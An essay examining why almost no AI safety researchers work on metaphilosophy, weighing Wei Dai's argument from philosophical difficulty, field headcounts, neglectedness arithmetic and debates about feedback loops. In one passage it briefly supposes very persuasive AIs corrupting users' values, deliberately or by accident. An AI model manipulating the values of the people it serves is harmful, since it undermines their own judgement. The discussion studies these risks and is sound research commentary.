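# Why So Few AI Safety Researchers Work on Metaphilosophy

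## What is metaphilosophy, and why would AI safety need it?

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how people should answer philosophical questions, and what counts as progress on them. It is a small but established branch of academic philosophy, and it has a few advocates in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. One of them, Wei Dai, a computer engineer best known for an early cryptocurrency design, has argued for many years that a good outcome from advanced AI may depend on somebody understanding how philosophical reasoning works. Almost nobody in AI safety works on this full time.

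Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) defines philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them and they have no established method for answering it. A chemist who wonders whether a powder contains lead knows how to find out, but someone who wonders whether the suffering of insects matters morally doesn't know what procedure would settle it. The definition also fits how subjects leave philosophy. Physics was "natural philosophy" until its practitioners agreed on how to test their claims.

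On this view, philosophy may be a method for tackling any problem, but a painfully slow one. Philosophers can always raise another counterargument, and no fixed number of rounds is sure to settle a dispute the way a proof does in mathematics. Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that may keep revising its output. The computer has solved a problem if it eventually stops revising and the last version is correct, but an observer can't tell whether the last revision has already happened. Similarly, philosophers could already have the right answer to an old question and have no way of knowing it.

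Because philosophical reasoning is so slow, it makes sense to use it to find faster methods. Philosophers worked out much of how science and logic should proceed, and other people then used those methods on particular problems. Dai wants to do the same for philosophy itself. "Solving" metaphilosophy, in his sense, means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as people understand mathematical reasoning. Mathematicians can say what a proof is and write a program that checks one, but nobody can do that for an argument about consciousness.

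Philosophical competence is how well a person or an AI reaches correct or well-justified answers to philosophical questions. One can have it without a theory of it, just as people reasoned well about numbers long before logicians described what a proof was. Dai thinks humans already do philosophy this way, slowly and without knowing how, and an AI might too. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes an AI's capability for good philosophy from its disposition to use that capability. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability by default and worries more about the disposition. An AI that can see the flaw in an argument may still present the argument if its training rewarded it for sounding convincing.

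Skill in other fields doesn't guarantee philosophical competence. Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) describes a machine that starts with a fixed set of probabilities, updates them on evidence by a fixed rule, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. It could be highly intelligent by most standards, yet it could never discover that its starting probabilities were wrong, because it relies on them to reach every conclusion.

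### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) connects this to AI, starting from the premise that a good long-run future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard. Carlsmith's examples are which beings deserve moral concern, what consciousness is, how to make decisions, and what ethical claims are about. People have made mistakes on such questions before, but a civilisation with powerful AI could act on them at enormous scale. Dai then lists five ways AI development could still go well, supposing that nothing else goes wrong with the AI.

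Humans could try to solve all the important philosophical problems beforehand and program the answers into an AI, but they may not have enough time. People have worked on some of these problems for hundreds or thousands of years without a final solution, and in 2010 Dai thought only decades were left.

They could instead solve metaphilosophy and program the solution into the AI, so that it can work out the answers itself. This replaces many hard problems with one, but that one is also philosophical. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running series of brief posts, Dai estimates that solving it may take at least several decades, judging by comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. He never expected it to be finished before human-level AI. In the discussion under his 2019 definition of philosophy, he said the work had a small chance of a high return.

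An AI could also learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or run simulations of humans who do the philosophy. Dai's worry about learning rests on a simple model in which a philosopher proposes new ideas and arguments, evaluates existing ones, and is changed by the experience in ways that affect later proposals and evaluations. Machine learning might copy the evaluation, but examples of genuinely new ideas are scarce, and the inner change leaves no direct trace in the texts a model learns from. The AI might therefore drift towards conclusions the philosopher would never have reached, and nobody could tell without a theory of how the philosopher reasons. Dai wrote this before large language models became good at argument, and in 2023 he said he was unsure how strong the argument was. However, the difficulty of detecting drift doesn't depend on how fluent the models are.

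Another possibility is that humanity develops AI, then agrees to stop further technological progress before it colonises space, and spends thousands or even millions of years thinking. Writers on the long-run future call this the long reflection. It requires rivals to keep an agreement that each would gain by breaking, and people's judgement not to decay in the meantime.

The last route relies on corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction and shutdown and does not pursue its own aims against its overseers. Some users will care about getting philosophy right. Their AIs keep them safe and get them a fair share of the universe's resources until they have the answers. For the future to be mostly good, enough users have to care, and ignorance must not cause a disaster while they think. Their values also have to withstand persuasion by very persuasive AIs. Someone might corrupt those values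 on purpose, or an AI might do it by accident through the questions it asks to learn what its user wants.

Dai concludes that each route is hard enough for something to go wrong, so the target that AI developers have to hit is smaller than it looks. The argument is informal. One reader objected that claiming to list the only ways forward usually shows a lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had listed only the ways people had thought of so far, and that when every plausible approach to a problem looks difficult, that is some evidence that the problem is difficult. This seems fair, though it doesn't prove that no easy way exists.

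More depends on what "good" means in the premise. Another reader pointed out that a pretty good future, with many people living happy lives, might need far less philosophy than the best possible one. If so, the argument is still a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because a great deal of value is at stake, but it leaves open whether a decent outcome depends on philosophy. Dai granted a significant chance that humanity gets lucky and a good enough answer turns out to be easy, but thought it unwise to rely on that. Carlsmith accepts that a good future probably needs right answers, but denies that anyone has to find them now, or even to know now what procedure would find them.

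### A choice between two populations

An invented example illustrates the kind of mistake Dai has in mind. Suppose an AI with great practical skill is planning a settlement around a distant star. It has the resources to build either a small world of 10 billion people, each with a wellbeing level of 80, or a large world of one trillion people, each at 2, but not both. Zero marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding, so everyone in both worlds has a life worth living.

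Which world the AI should build depends on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Under the total view, the better outcome has the larger sum of wellbeing. That sum is 800 billion in the small world and 2 trillion in the large one, so the AI should build the large world. The average view compares wellbeing per person instead, and it favors the small world, where the average is 80 rather than 2.

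A third family of theories, critical-level views, counts a life as an improvement only by the amount it exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 1, the small world scores 790 billion and the large world one trillion. With a threshold of 2, they score 780 billion and zero. The large world scores higher if the threshold is below about 1.2, and the small world scores higher if it is above that. No instrument can measure where the threshold lies.

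The AI's engineers can check that the habitats hold air, that the forecasts of wellbeing are accurate, and that the AI applies its theory without arithmetic errors. Suppose it builds the large world, and a trillion people live at level 2, as forecast. If the average view is right, the AI has made a huge mistake, even though every measurement matches its predictions. Asking the inhabitants wouldn't help, because they are glad to be alive, as the people of the small world would have been. Comparing the AI's choice with the judgement of human experts wouldn't help either, because that measures agreement with the experts, who disagree with one another.

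Philosophers have to test theories of population ethics by argument. The average view implies that if everyone alive is in torment, adding more people in slightly milder torment makes things better. The total view implies that for any population of very happy people, some vast population with lives barely worth living would be better. Most people find both results hard to accept. Such results count against a theory, but a determined defender can accept them. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog treats the answers to philosophical questions as generally unverifiable, but still lists the falsity of the average view among the things philosophers today plausibly know. If that is right, people can learn something about population ethics without experiments. An AI might learn it too, but its makers would have to judge that by the quality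 of its reasoning, because they couldn't tell from the finished settlement.

### How Dai arrived at the question

*Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) describes how Dai reached metaphilosophy by asking where each subject that interested him came from. He was interested in science at about 10, and at about 15 in the philosophy of science, which asks why the scientific method works. At about 20, he found what looked like an elegant answer in probability theory: start by giving more weight to hypotheses that a short computer program could express, then revise the weights as evidence comes in.

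That answer ran into puzzles about an observer's own position, such as what you should believe about who or where you are if somebody may have copied you or wiped your memory. Dai couldn't solve these, and at 25 he turned to decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, because one can derive probabilities from rational choices. Dai's *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025) recounts his resulting idea that an agent can sidestep the puzzles by never updating its beliefs and instead picking the best overall policy. But decision theory had hard problems of its own, and by 35 he was asking where it comes from. It seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, so he wanted to know what doing philosophy is.

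Dai also began to fear an eventual AI takeover after reading a Vernor Vinge novel as a first-year computer science student. He assumed that plenty of smarter and harder-working people would deal with the core of the problem, so he went into cryptography to help indirectly by making networks more secure. Income from a software product let him give up paid work in his late twenties, and since then he has been free to study things that no employer or funder asked for.

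At 45, having made little progress working alone, he asked, "Why is there virtually nobody else interested in metaphilosophy or ensuring AI philosophical competence", when other parts of AI safety were attracting money and talent? He added that people who found the problem too hard to work on could at least warn about it. He had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find and had never heard it mentioned.

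Dai guessed that each step he took from science to metaphilosophy had left behind 90 to 99 percent of his fellow travellers. Four such steps would leave between one person in ten thousand and one in a hundred million. This might explain why so few people who start from curiosity reach metaphilosophy, but it explains less about those who come to AI safety because they fear a bad future. Dai described four of these people he knew, without naming them. One expected the first well-behaved advanced AI to gain a long lead and produce digital copies of human minds, which could then do the philosophy. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to write it up. The third kept metaphilosophy in mind while doing other safety work, and the fourth thought it important and neglected but felt better suited to making AI follow its users' intentions. Dai was still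 raising the issue in 2026, in Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*.

The proposed explanations go well beyond those four people. One is that philosophy has no experiment or proof checker to correct a researcher who goes wrong. Another is that even real progress is hard for funders, employers and policymakers to recognise. A third is that money and careers favour people who train and test models. Some people suspect the problem has no solution, and others believe it can wait until more capable AI is available to help.

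## How few people work on it, and what does a small number show?

Nobody has published a count of the people who study metaphilosophy for AI safety, but counts of the surrounding field give a fair idea of how small the number must be.

### Counts of the field

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each of 70 organisations that have done technical AI safety research, meaning research on AI systems themselves rather than on policy. Two half-time researchers count as one FTE. The 67 organisations still active had an estimated 604 FTEs in total. Another 500 or so FTEs worked on governance, advocacy and other non-technical questions. McAleese estimated that the technical side was growing by 21 percent a year, which would bring it to roughly 750 FTEs by late 2026 if the pace has held.

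None of McAleese's categories is metaphilosophy. The nearest is agent foundations, in which researchers look for exact definitions of concepts such as agency, goals and rational choice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had 10 people on this, but McAleese marks its research as closed in 2024. That leaves CORAL with 2 FTEs, Dovetail Research with 5 and Orthogonal with 1. These 8 make up 1.3 percent of the technical field. Interpretability, the study of what a trained model computes internally, has 122 in the same table.

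These figures are rough. McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, its people on LinkedIn and its published work, and made an intuitive guess. At the large AI companies he counted only teams that seemed to work full time on safety or interpretability, which gave 40 FTEs for Anthropic and 30 for Google DeepMind. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese agreed that his estimate might be too low, partly because many employees work on safety only some of the time. Another reader said dozens of organisations were missing, and McAleese replied that he had never come across the ones the reader named and would add them.

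Another reader noticed that McAleese's 2025 count gave higher figures for past years than his 2022 count had, and inferred that the current total might be 50 to 100 percent too low. This inference is weakened by a change in McAleese's method. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, but in 2025 he assumed that each had been its present size since it was founded, which by itself raises the figures for past years.

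Even if the true total is 1,200, metaphilosophy's share would go up only if the missing people were working on it. A few might be, because a list of organisations tends to leave out people who work alone, and Dai has no employer. But McAleese included two individuals by name, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, with one FTE each. A single researcher with a well-known full-time programme on metaphilosophy could have been listed too.

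Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts the field by research agenda rather than by employer. It covers about 800 papers, posts and other links, and gives FTE estimates for most agendas. Metaphilosophy would naturally belong in its theory section, which has entries on several topics, including agent foundations, corrigible AI and how minds form concepts, but none on metaphilosophy. The theory section of the previous year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, has none either. The 2024 edition does have an entry for an agenda with half an FTE, on a mathematical definition of the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, so small size wouldn't have kept metaphilosophy out.

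Both editions favour work that is easy to see. Arb Research tried to include early-stage work but admits it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". Legible work is work that outsiders such as funders can easily recognise and judge, and Arb Research describes it as work you can already write a paper on. The 2024 reviewers also left out exploratory research that had no manifesto. The lack of a metaphilosophy entry is therefore good evidence that nobody has a named, public programme with a stream of papers on it, but weaker evidence about people who think about the subject and publish little. The 2025 edition does list one closely related piece, under agent foundations, about what foundational topics a well-behaved AI should prioritise before anyone makes irreversible decisions.

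### Philosophers in AI safety and at AI companies

Another approach is to count the philosophers who work on AI. In October 2025 Dai asked Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk, how many there were. Dai could name only one who worked closely with alignment researchers, Amanda Askell at Anthropic. Ord guessed that maybe 50 philosophers engage with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good.

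The guess of 50 is a count of people, most of whom work far less than full time on the problems Dai cares about. Ord said that he, Carlsmith and William MacAskill, another Oxford-trained philosopher, had each worked on some of these problems, though he himself had done so only occasionally. He also thought that some of the 50 had given up philosophy to do alignment research. He thought the other 99 percent of academic philosophers had never heard that such work was possible and probably wouldn't change fields if they had.

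AI companies have hired more philosophers since then. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), a list on a philosophy news site, named four at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind in March 2026. In July it added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character" and planned to keep teaching at New York University. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* names one more at DeepMind, Henry Shevlin. These lists are surely incomplete. In June 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers, according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). The Week also repeats a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "hundreds of moral philosophers" helped design ChatGPT's rules. That number more likely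 counts people the company consulted than full-time employees.

The count depends on how the laboratory philosophers spend their time. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) describes his new job as helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the document that sets out how it should behave. That job involves a lot of philosophy, such as deciding what the model should do when honesty and kindness conflict. But someone could settle hundreds of such cases without asking what makes a philosophical argument good. Carlsmith has also asked that question, in his 2026 essay on human-like philosophy, so at least one laboratory philosopher spends part of his time on metaphilosophy.

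Some contract work bears more directly on philosophical competence. In the comments on the Daily Nous list, the philosopher Samuel Elgin describes doing light consulting for AI firms. He gives a model a dilemma, usually a moral one, and asks what people ought to do and why. He then challenges the weak points of its argument and reports to the firm which parts of the reasoning went well. A second commenter does the same job. This is a direct attempt to make models better at philosophy, but Elgin judges the arguments by his own trained sense of what is good, and Dai wants someone to explain that sense.

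### Is the work happening under other names?

The count may be so low only because people who work on the problem call it something else. Forethought, which studies how society should prepare for very capable AI, may be an example. McAleese classes it as non-technical and estimates that it has 8 FTEs. It has published a piece by Bentham's Bulldog on whether AI can do philosophy and has interviewed Dai. Some readers of Dai say Forethought already does metaphilosophy as part of its strategy research, while others say its work is not what Dai means. Both have a point, because a forecaster can study whether AI will be good at philosophy, and what would follow if it were, by looking at what models can do and how fast they improve, without a theory of what they would have to do to be right.

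Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is another candidate. Kosoy, who leads CORAL, wants a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and the AIs people want, and that defines exactly what it means for the two to be aligned. Arb Research counts 3 FTEs working on the agenda, but these are largely the same people as McAleese's 2 at CORAL, so adding the figures would count most of them twice. Part of the plan is to repair formal epistemology, the mathematical study of how beliefs should respond to evidence. This overlaps with metaphilosophy, because a full account of good reasoning would include an account of learning. But most of the theory concerns agents that act, observe what happens and do better next time, whereas the AI that has to choose between the two populations on its distant star can't learn from observation whether it chose well.

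Metaphilosophy has a long history in academic philosophy. Plato, Kant and the pragmatists all had views on what philosophy is for and how to do it, and the journal *Metaphilosophy* has been running since 1970. If academic work counts, the number of people working on metaphilosophy is certainly not zero, but it is unclear how much of their work an AI developer could use. For example, an academic might conclude that intuitions about imaginary cases are decent evidence in some areas. That is relevant to Dai's project, but a developer would need a much more precise account of philosophical reasoning to check an AI against.

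The answer depends on what one counts. None of these lists includes a full-time position devoted to metaphilosophy for AI. As a rough estimate, if ten laboratory philosophers each spend a fifth of their time on it, which is probably generous, they amount to 2 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Another 1 for Forethought, 1 for Kosoy's group, and 1 for Dai and anyone else working independently bring the total to 5, compared with roughly 600 for the technical field as a whole. Most of those 600 do empirical safety research, which means they train, test or inspect actual models and learn from the results.

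### What one more person would be worth

A small field can be a good place to go, because the people already there have not yet done the easy parts. Effective altruists often express this with a formula that multiplies the importance of a problem, its tractability and its neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem. Tractability is how large a share people would solve if they increased their effort by a given percentage. Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one extra person would bring. Written out, the middle terms cancel:

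(good ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ % more effort) × (% more effort ÷ extra person) = good ÷ extra person

Getting numbers from this requires an assumption about how progress depends on the size of the field. A common choice is logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the workforce solves the same additional share of the problem. If *V* is the value of solving the whole problem, *N* is the number of people working on it, and *k* is a measure of tractability, then *N* people produce a value of *kV* ln *N* plus a constant, and the next person adds about *kV/N*.

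With 5 people in metaphilosophy and 600 in empirical safety research, the next person adds *kV*/5 in the first field and *kV*/600 in the second, where each field has its own *kV*. If the two values of *kV* were equal, an extra metaphilosopher would do 120 times as much good as an extra empirical researcher. The metaphilosopher would still do more good if metaphilosophy's *kV* were 50 times smaller, and they would do equal good if it were 120 times smaller.

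On these assumptions, someone could believe that metaphilosophy is far less important and far harder than empirical work and still recommend it to the next person who asks. That result is suspicious, and the formula does fail for very small fields. As *N* approaches zero, *kV/N* grows without limit, so the first person to work on any problem would contribute more than everyone in interpretability put together, even if the work had almost no chance of making AI safer.

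One fix is to replace *N* with *N* + 10, so that the curve flattens when a field has fewer than about ten people. Metaphilosophy's advantage then falls from 120 to about 40, and with nobody in the field it would be 61 rather than infinite. The choice of 10 is arbitrary, and the first few people in a real field might achieve even less than this formula predicts. A researcher with no colleagues has nobody to catch mistakes or suggest a better approach. The third person in a field may therefore achieve more than the first did, whereas logarithmic returns predict the opposite.

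It's also unclear what *N* should be. If a hundred academics work on what philosophy is, and all of their results are useful for AI, then the field has 105 people and its advantage over empirical research is about 6. One could count past work too, since easy discoveries only need to be made once. Philosophers have been thinking about their own methods for more than two thousand years, so perhaps little easy work remains. Dai would presumably reply that hardly any of them were trying to write down a method for a machine. That reply is weaker if their work transfers to AI anyway, in which case metaphilosophy is better seen as a large field with few recent results.

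A more basic problem with plugging a small *N* into the formula is that it treats *k* as known independently of *N*, when people usually avoid problems they expect to make no progress on. A field may be small because nobody noticed it, or because several clever people tried it, made no progress and left. In the second case, the field is small because *k* is low. So the fact that almost nobody works on metaphilosophy makes an extra person look more valuable in the formula, but it is also a reason to think the formula's other terms are low.

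### What neglect is evidence of

How much the small number of researchers should affect the decision to work on metaphilosophy depends on why people stay away. Suppose metaphilosophy counts as a good bet if one more full-time person would do more good there than in empirical safety research. Before looking at any head counts, you give this a probability of 0.2, and then you learn that the field is almost empty.

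In the first scenario, researchers choose problems on merit. If metaphilosophy were a good bet, people would probably have noticed and started working on it, so the chance that it would still be neglected is only 0.1. If it were a bad bet, the chance is 0.9. The prior probability that it is a good bet is 0.2. The probability that it is both good and neglected is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the probability that it is both bad and neglected is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The neglect therefore lowers the probability that it is a good bet from 0.2 to 0.02 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.03.

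Salaries, grants and prestige might instead push people away from this work whatever its merits. The chance of an empty field would then be 0.9 if the work was a good bet and 0.95 if it was a bad one. The same calculation gives 0.18 ÷ 0.94, or about 0.19, barely below the starting 0.2, so the head count would be almost no evidence about whether the work is a good bet.

| Why the field is empty | Chance of neglect if a good bet | Chance of neglect if a bad bet | Probability of a good bet, given neglect |
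|---|---|---|---|
| People judge the work on merit | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Incentives keep people away regardless | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| People have never heard of it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Merit or incentives, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.925 | 0.12 |

All of these inputs are invented, but the gap between 0.03 and 0.19 can easily change a decision. Suppose that a person working on metaphilosophy does ten times as much good as they would in empirical research if metaphilosophy is a good bet, and none otherwise. Then the expected value of moving one person from empirical research to metaphilosophy is 0.3 times that of leaving them where they are on the merit story, and 1.9 times on the incentives story.

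However, none of the numbers in the last column is above 0.2. Showing that incentives explain the neglect removes a reason for pessimism about metaphilosophy, but it can't make the work more promising than you thought before you looked at the head count. A higher number would need other support, such as Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty or actual progress.

The row for people who have never heard of the problem may be closer to the truth than it looks. The 600 researchers who work on other things haven't all rejected metaphilosophy, because people can only reject an option they have considered, and Dai reported in 2023 that he had never heard the problem come up on an AI risk podcast. The informative cases are the people who know the argument and still do something else. There are perhaps a few dozen of them, and the four whom Dai described in 2023 weren't dismissive. The silence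 is probably still some evidence that the problem is unpromising, since people who had looked at it and found it promising would have talked about it, but it is much weaker evidence than 600 considered rejections would be.

We can sort the explanations without guessing these probabilities. For each reason people give for staying away, the test is whether it would still keep them away if pay, prestige and job security all followed the good that work could be expected to do. If the reason would lose its force, it was never evidence that the work has low value. It points to mispricing, a gap between what work is worth and the money, reward or attention it gets. If people would still stay away, the reason probably reflects something about the work itself.

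Suppose a mathematician avoids a problem because no journal publishes partial results on it. If she were paid what those results are worth, she might well start working on it. Suppose another avoids it because he has good grounds to think it has no solution. Offering him a fair reward would change nothing, because the fair reward for zero expected progress is zero.

The words "expected to do" mean that researchers in the test receive the expected value of their work in advance, so that an ordinary dislike of risk isn't mistaken for a fault in the work. Dai thought his own work on metaphilosophy had a small chance of a high return. If researchers were paid only for results, most people in that position would earn nothing, and a cautious person would avoid even work with a very high expected value.

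The test should also apply to the field rather than to one person. Dai's acquaintance who felt better suited to making AI follow its users' intentions would probably stay in that work under any pay scheme, and rightly so. That choice is evidence about the person's talents, but not about how valuable metaphilosophy would be if someone with the right talents worked on it. It would start to count against the field only if hardly anyone had those talents.

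Some explanations for the neglect of metaphilosophy have two parts. If no experiment can correct philosophers' mistakes, they may make less progress, which fair rewards can't fix. Funders may also have trouble seeing the progress philosophers do make, which fair rewards would fix by definition. We have to estimate how much of the neglect comes from each part. Once you have examined a reason directly, you shouldn't count the small number of researchers against metaphilosophy a second time. Similarly, if you already know that a restaurant is empty because the road outside is closed, you can't learn anything more about the food from the lack of customers.

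### At least one person?

People who disagree about these probabilities might still agree that somebody should work on metaphilosophy full time. The argument is that funders can treat AI safety research as a portfolio, with most people working on problems that look tractable and a few on problems that will matter if the majority turns out to be wrong. One person out of 604 is less than 0.2% of the field. If returns are logarithmic, moving that person loses very little, because the 604th researcher in a field adds so little.

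The case is stronger if the other 603 could all be wrong together. Many of them assume, in some form, that you can find out whether an AI is safe by testing it or looking inside it. In the example of the two populations, the AI passes every test its engineers can run and might still make a terrible choice. If that kind of failure is what ruins the future, another interpretability researcher probably won't help much, but a metaphilosopher might.

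One reader of Dai made roughly this argument and asked whether even one FTE was really too many. He added that it isn't enough to answer that existing plans already cover the problem. Metaphilosophy is of interest because our standards for judging those plans could be badly wrong, and anyone who uses those standards to reject it is assuming that they aren't.

If relied on heavily, this last step would justify work on any eccentric theory, because anyone who holds one can say that the usual standards are biased against it. A field of 600 people can't give a full-time job to each of 600 eccentric theories. A theory has to meet some minimum level of plausibility, and ordinary standards have to set that level because no others are available yet. Metaphilosophy seems to meet it. Carlsmith has written about the problem at length even though he disagrees with Dai about how urgent it is, and Forethought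 has given it space. Most eccentric theories never get that much attention from informed people who disagree.

The second reader accepted that some people should do this work but worried about its scope. He thought that someone who tries to find the ground truth on every philosophical question will get nowhere, and might then use the lack of a solution to argue for policies with very large downsides, such as a pause in AI development, without having shown why the problem needs a solution. He wanted a much narrower project. The first reader answered that narrowing the project too early brings back the assumptions it was supposed to question. They disagree about whether anyone can identify a useful, manageable part of metaphilosophy before understanding the whole. A single researcher could start on such a part, but if nobody can identify one, one person is probably too few, especially without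 colleagues who know the subject well enough to find the mistakes.

The portfolio argument also gives little guidance on how many people should work on metaphilosophy beyond the first few. It works because the first person takes almost nothing away from the rest of the field and covers a possibility that nobody else covers. The fiftieth person would take away about as much, but 49 others would already be working on the same possibility, so the case for hiring a fiftieth has to rest on how tractable the problem is.

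## Can there be progress without experiments to correct mistakes?

A feedback loop is a repeated check of ideas against something that can show them wrong. Engineers use one when they change a design and test it again, and mathematicians use one when they run each draft of a proof through a checking program. Philosophers have few checks of this kind. Some people in AI safety therefore expect little from metaphilosophy, even if clever people work on it.

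### How mistakes build up

Suppose a philosopher makes a 20-step argument in which each step depends on the one before and has a 95% chance of being right. If the mistakes are independent, the whole argument has about a 36% chance of being right (0.95²⁰). A 100-step argument has about a 0.6% chance.

Now suppose a colleague checks each step before the philosopher goes on, and fixes 80 percent of the mistakes. The chance of an uncorrected mistake in each step falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the probability that the 20-step argument is right becomes 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. Even a colleague who fixes only half of the mistakes raises that probability from 0.36 to 0.60. So a check can help a lot even if it is much worse than an experiment.

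The frequency of checks also matters. Suppose a perfect check reveals whether the philosopher has made a mistake in the work since the last check, but not where. If she has, she must redo all of that work until it passes. The table shows the average total number of steps she has to do.

| When the check comes | 20-step argument | 100-step argument |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 21 | 105 |
| After every five steps | 26 | 129 |
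| Only at the end | 56 | about 17,000 |

This model underestimates how reliable philosophy can be, because philosophers often support a conclusion with several separate arguments rather than one long chain. If three independent 20-step arguments support the same conclusion, the chance that at least one of them is correct at every step is 1 − 0.64³, or 0.74. But three arguments by the same person are seldom independent, because they often rely on the same intuition.

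### Leahy's case for contact with reality

Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, made the best-known version of this objection in the discussion under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. He wrote that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. He worried that topics like metaphilosophy absorb clever young people forever, or until their funding runs out. He cared about the subject himself, but expected building a company to clear up more of his philosophical confusion than thinking hard in isolation would.

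Dai found this hard to make sense of, and asked which philosophical questions Leahy expected to get clearer about and for examples of people who had succeeded this way. Leahy replied that it was more natural to ask what anyone can make progress on *without* constant contact with reality. Physicists build particle accelerators and space telescopes to get small amounts of evidence about fundamental questions. Leahy thought that people who want to understand the foundations of philosophy should expect to do something equally demanding, such as founding institutions or persuading people. He said that raising money, debating in public and failing a lot had taught him more about practical decisions and his own values than reading could have in the same time.

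He also proposed testing philosophy by whether it makes you stronger. Someone who had solved metaphilosophy should be able to develop new sciences very quickly, win the support of billionaires, and build organisations that last for generations.

This only partly answers Dai. Leahy's one example is himself, and what he learned was mostly practical. A founder finds out whether customers will pay, but she could run an excellent company for 40 years without learning anything about where the threshold lies in a critical-level view. His test has a similar problem, because people can win over billionaires with bad arguments, and the AI that put a trillion people around its distant star was extremely capable. The test works where bad philosophy gets in the way of practical success, as confusion about evidence or causes often does, but it doesn't work for most of ethics.

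AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* defines wisdom in a way Leahy might like. By this definition, a wise person has rules for judging other rules. Given a way of planning or drawing conclusions, she can predict what would happen in the world to someone who used it, and other people can check her predictions. But it defines philosophy as dividing reality as a whole into parts, which become the subjects of particular fields. You could test a division by whether the resulting fields are productive, but that might take centuries.

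Another commenter argued that philosophy is something people do in the world, so a good enough theory of psychology and society would explain it. Dai agreed that understanding how people do philosophy would probably help a lot. But he mainly wants to know how they *should* do it, because he thinks humans do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise good philosophy.

Dai's example was Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. It has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. Dai thinks you should take only the closed box. Many professional philosophers would take both, because the million is already there or it isn't, so taking both gets you $1,000 more either way.

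An experiment wouldn't settle whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem. In the discussion under *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), one commenter was baffled that anyone could admit that people who take one box leave richer on average and still argue for taking both. Another replied that the problem's description practically states this, so anyone who defends taking both already knows it. If a casino ran the game with real money, both sides would predict the same payouts but disagree about what they show.

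### Borrowed rules of thumb

A third commenter in the 2023 discussion had a milder view than Leahy's. In this view, people learn rules of thumb in areas with feedback, such as science and everyday life, then apply them to questions without it. The rules sometimes work there, but more often they fail. A good philosopher has good rules, a good sense of when to apply them, and some luck. If this is right, philosophy gets riskier the further it goes from the areas where people tested the rules.

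Dai said the account didn't fit his own experience. He had gone from probability theory to puzzles about copied observers and then to decision theory, and he couldn't see which rules from areas with feedback he had applied. Perhaps he had used something like "computer science is cool, so apply it to philosophical problems". But a rule that coarse wouldn't explain how detailed philosophical reasoning works or help anyone build an AI that is good at it.

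The commenter then suggested the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose you think there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 percent chance of no rain. You would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. You would spend $1.20 and get back $1 either way. Gamblers learned to avoid this with real money at stake, and philosophers turned it into an argument that all rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability.

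The argument gets weaker as it moves away from gambling. If somebody copies you and both copies lose the same bet, you can't tell from ordinary betting whether you have lost once or twice. Dai's trouble with probability theory began with cases like this. The argument is weaker still in population ethics, since nobody will ever pay out on a bet about whether the average view of population ethics is true.

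The commenter's other example was Socrates, who liked to compare a confusing thing with a familiar one. For example, strength and health aren't very different in men and women, so perhaps virtue isn't either. The commenter admitted that this method can easily go wrong. Someone who started from height or beards could argue for the opposite conclusion.

However, distance from experience isn't always dangerous. Mathematicians started with counting and now study spaces with infinitely many dimensions, which are further from daily life than most of ethics is. They can go that far because they can check each step of a proof. Philosophers could do the same if they had an equally good way to check their reasoning.

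### What could replace an experiment?

One participant in the 2023 discussion accepted a philosophical answer if it seemed intuitive, consistent and simple after enough reflection. Another objected that intuitions vary, which is one reason philosophers tend not to converge. But applying these criteria is a reasonable description of what philosophers do when they can't run an experiment.

Consistency is the easiest of these to check. If someone's claims contradict one another, at least one is false. But you can't learn which one from a consistency check, or use it to choose between theories that are each consistent. The total view, the average view and every critical-level view are all consistent, because each is a formula that gives one score to each population. A person can reflect carefully, remove every contradiction from her beliefs, and still be wrong because her starting assumptions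 were false.

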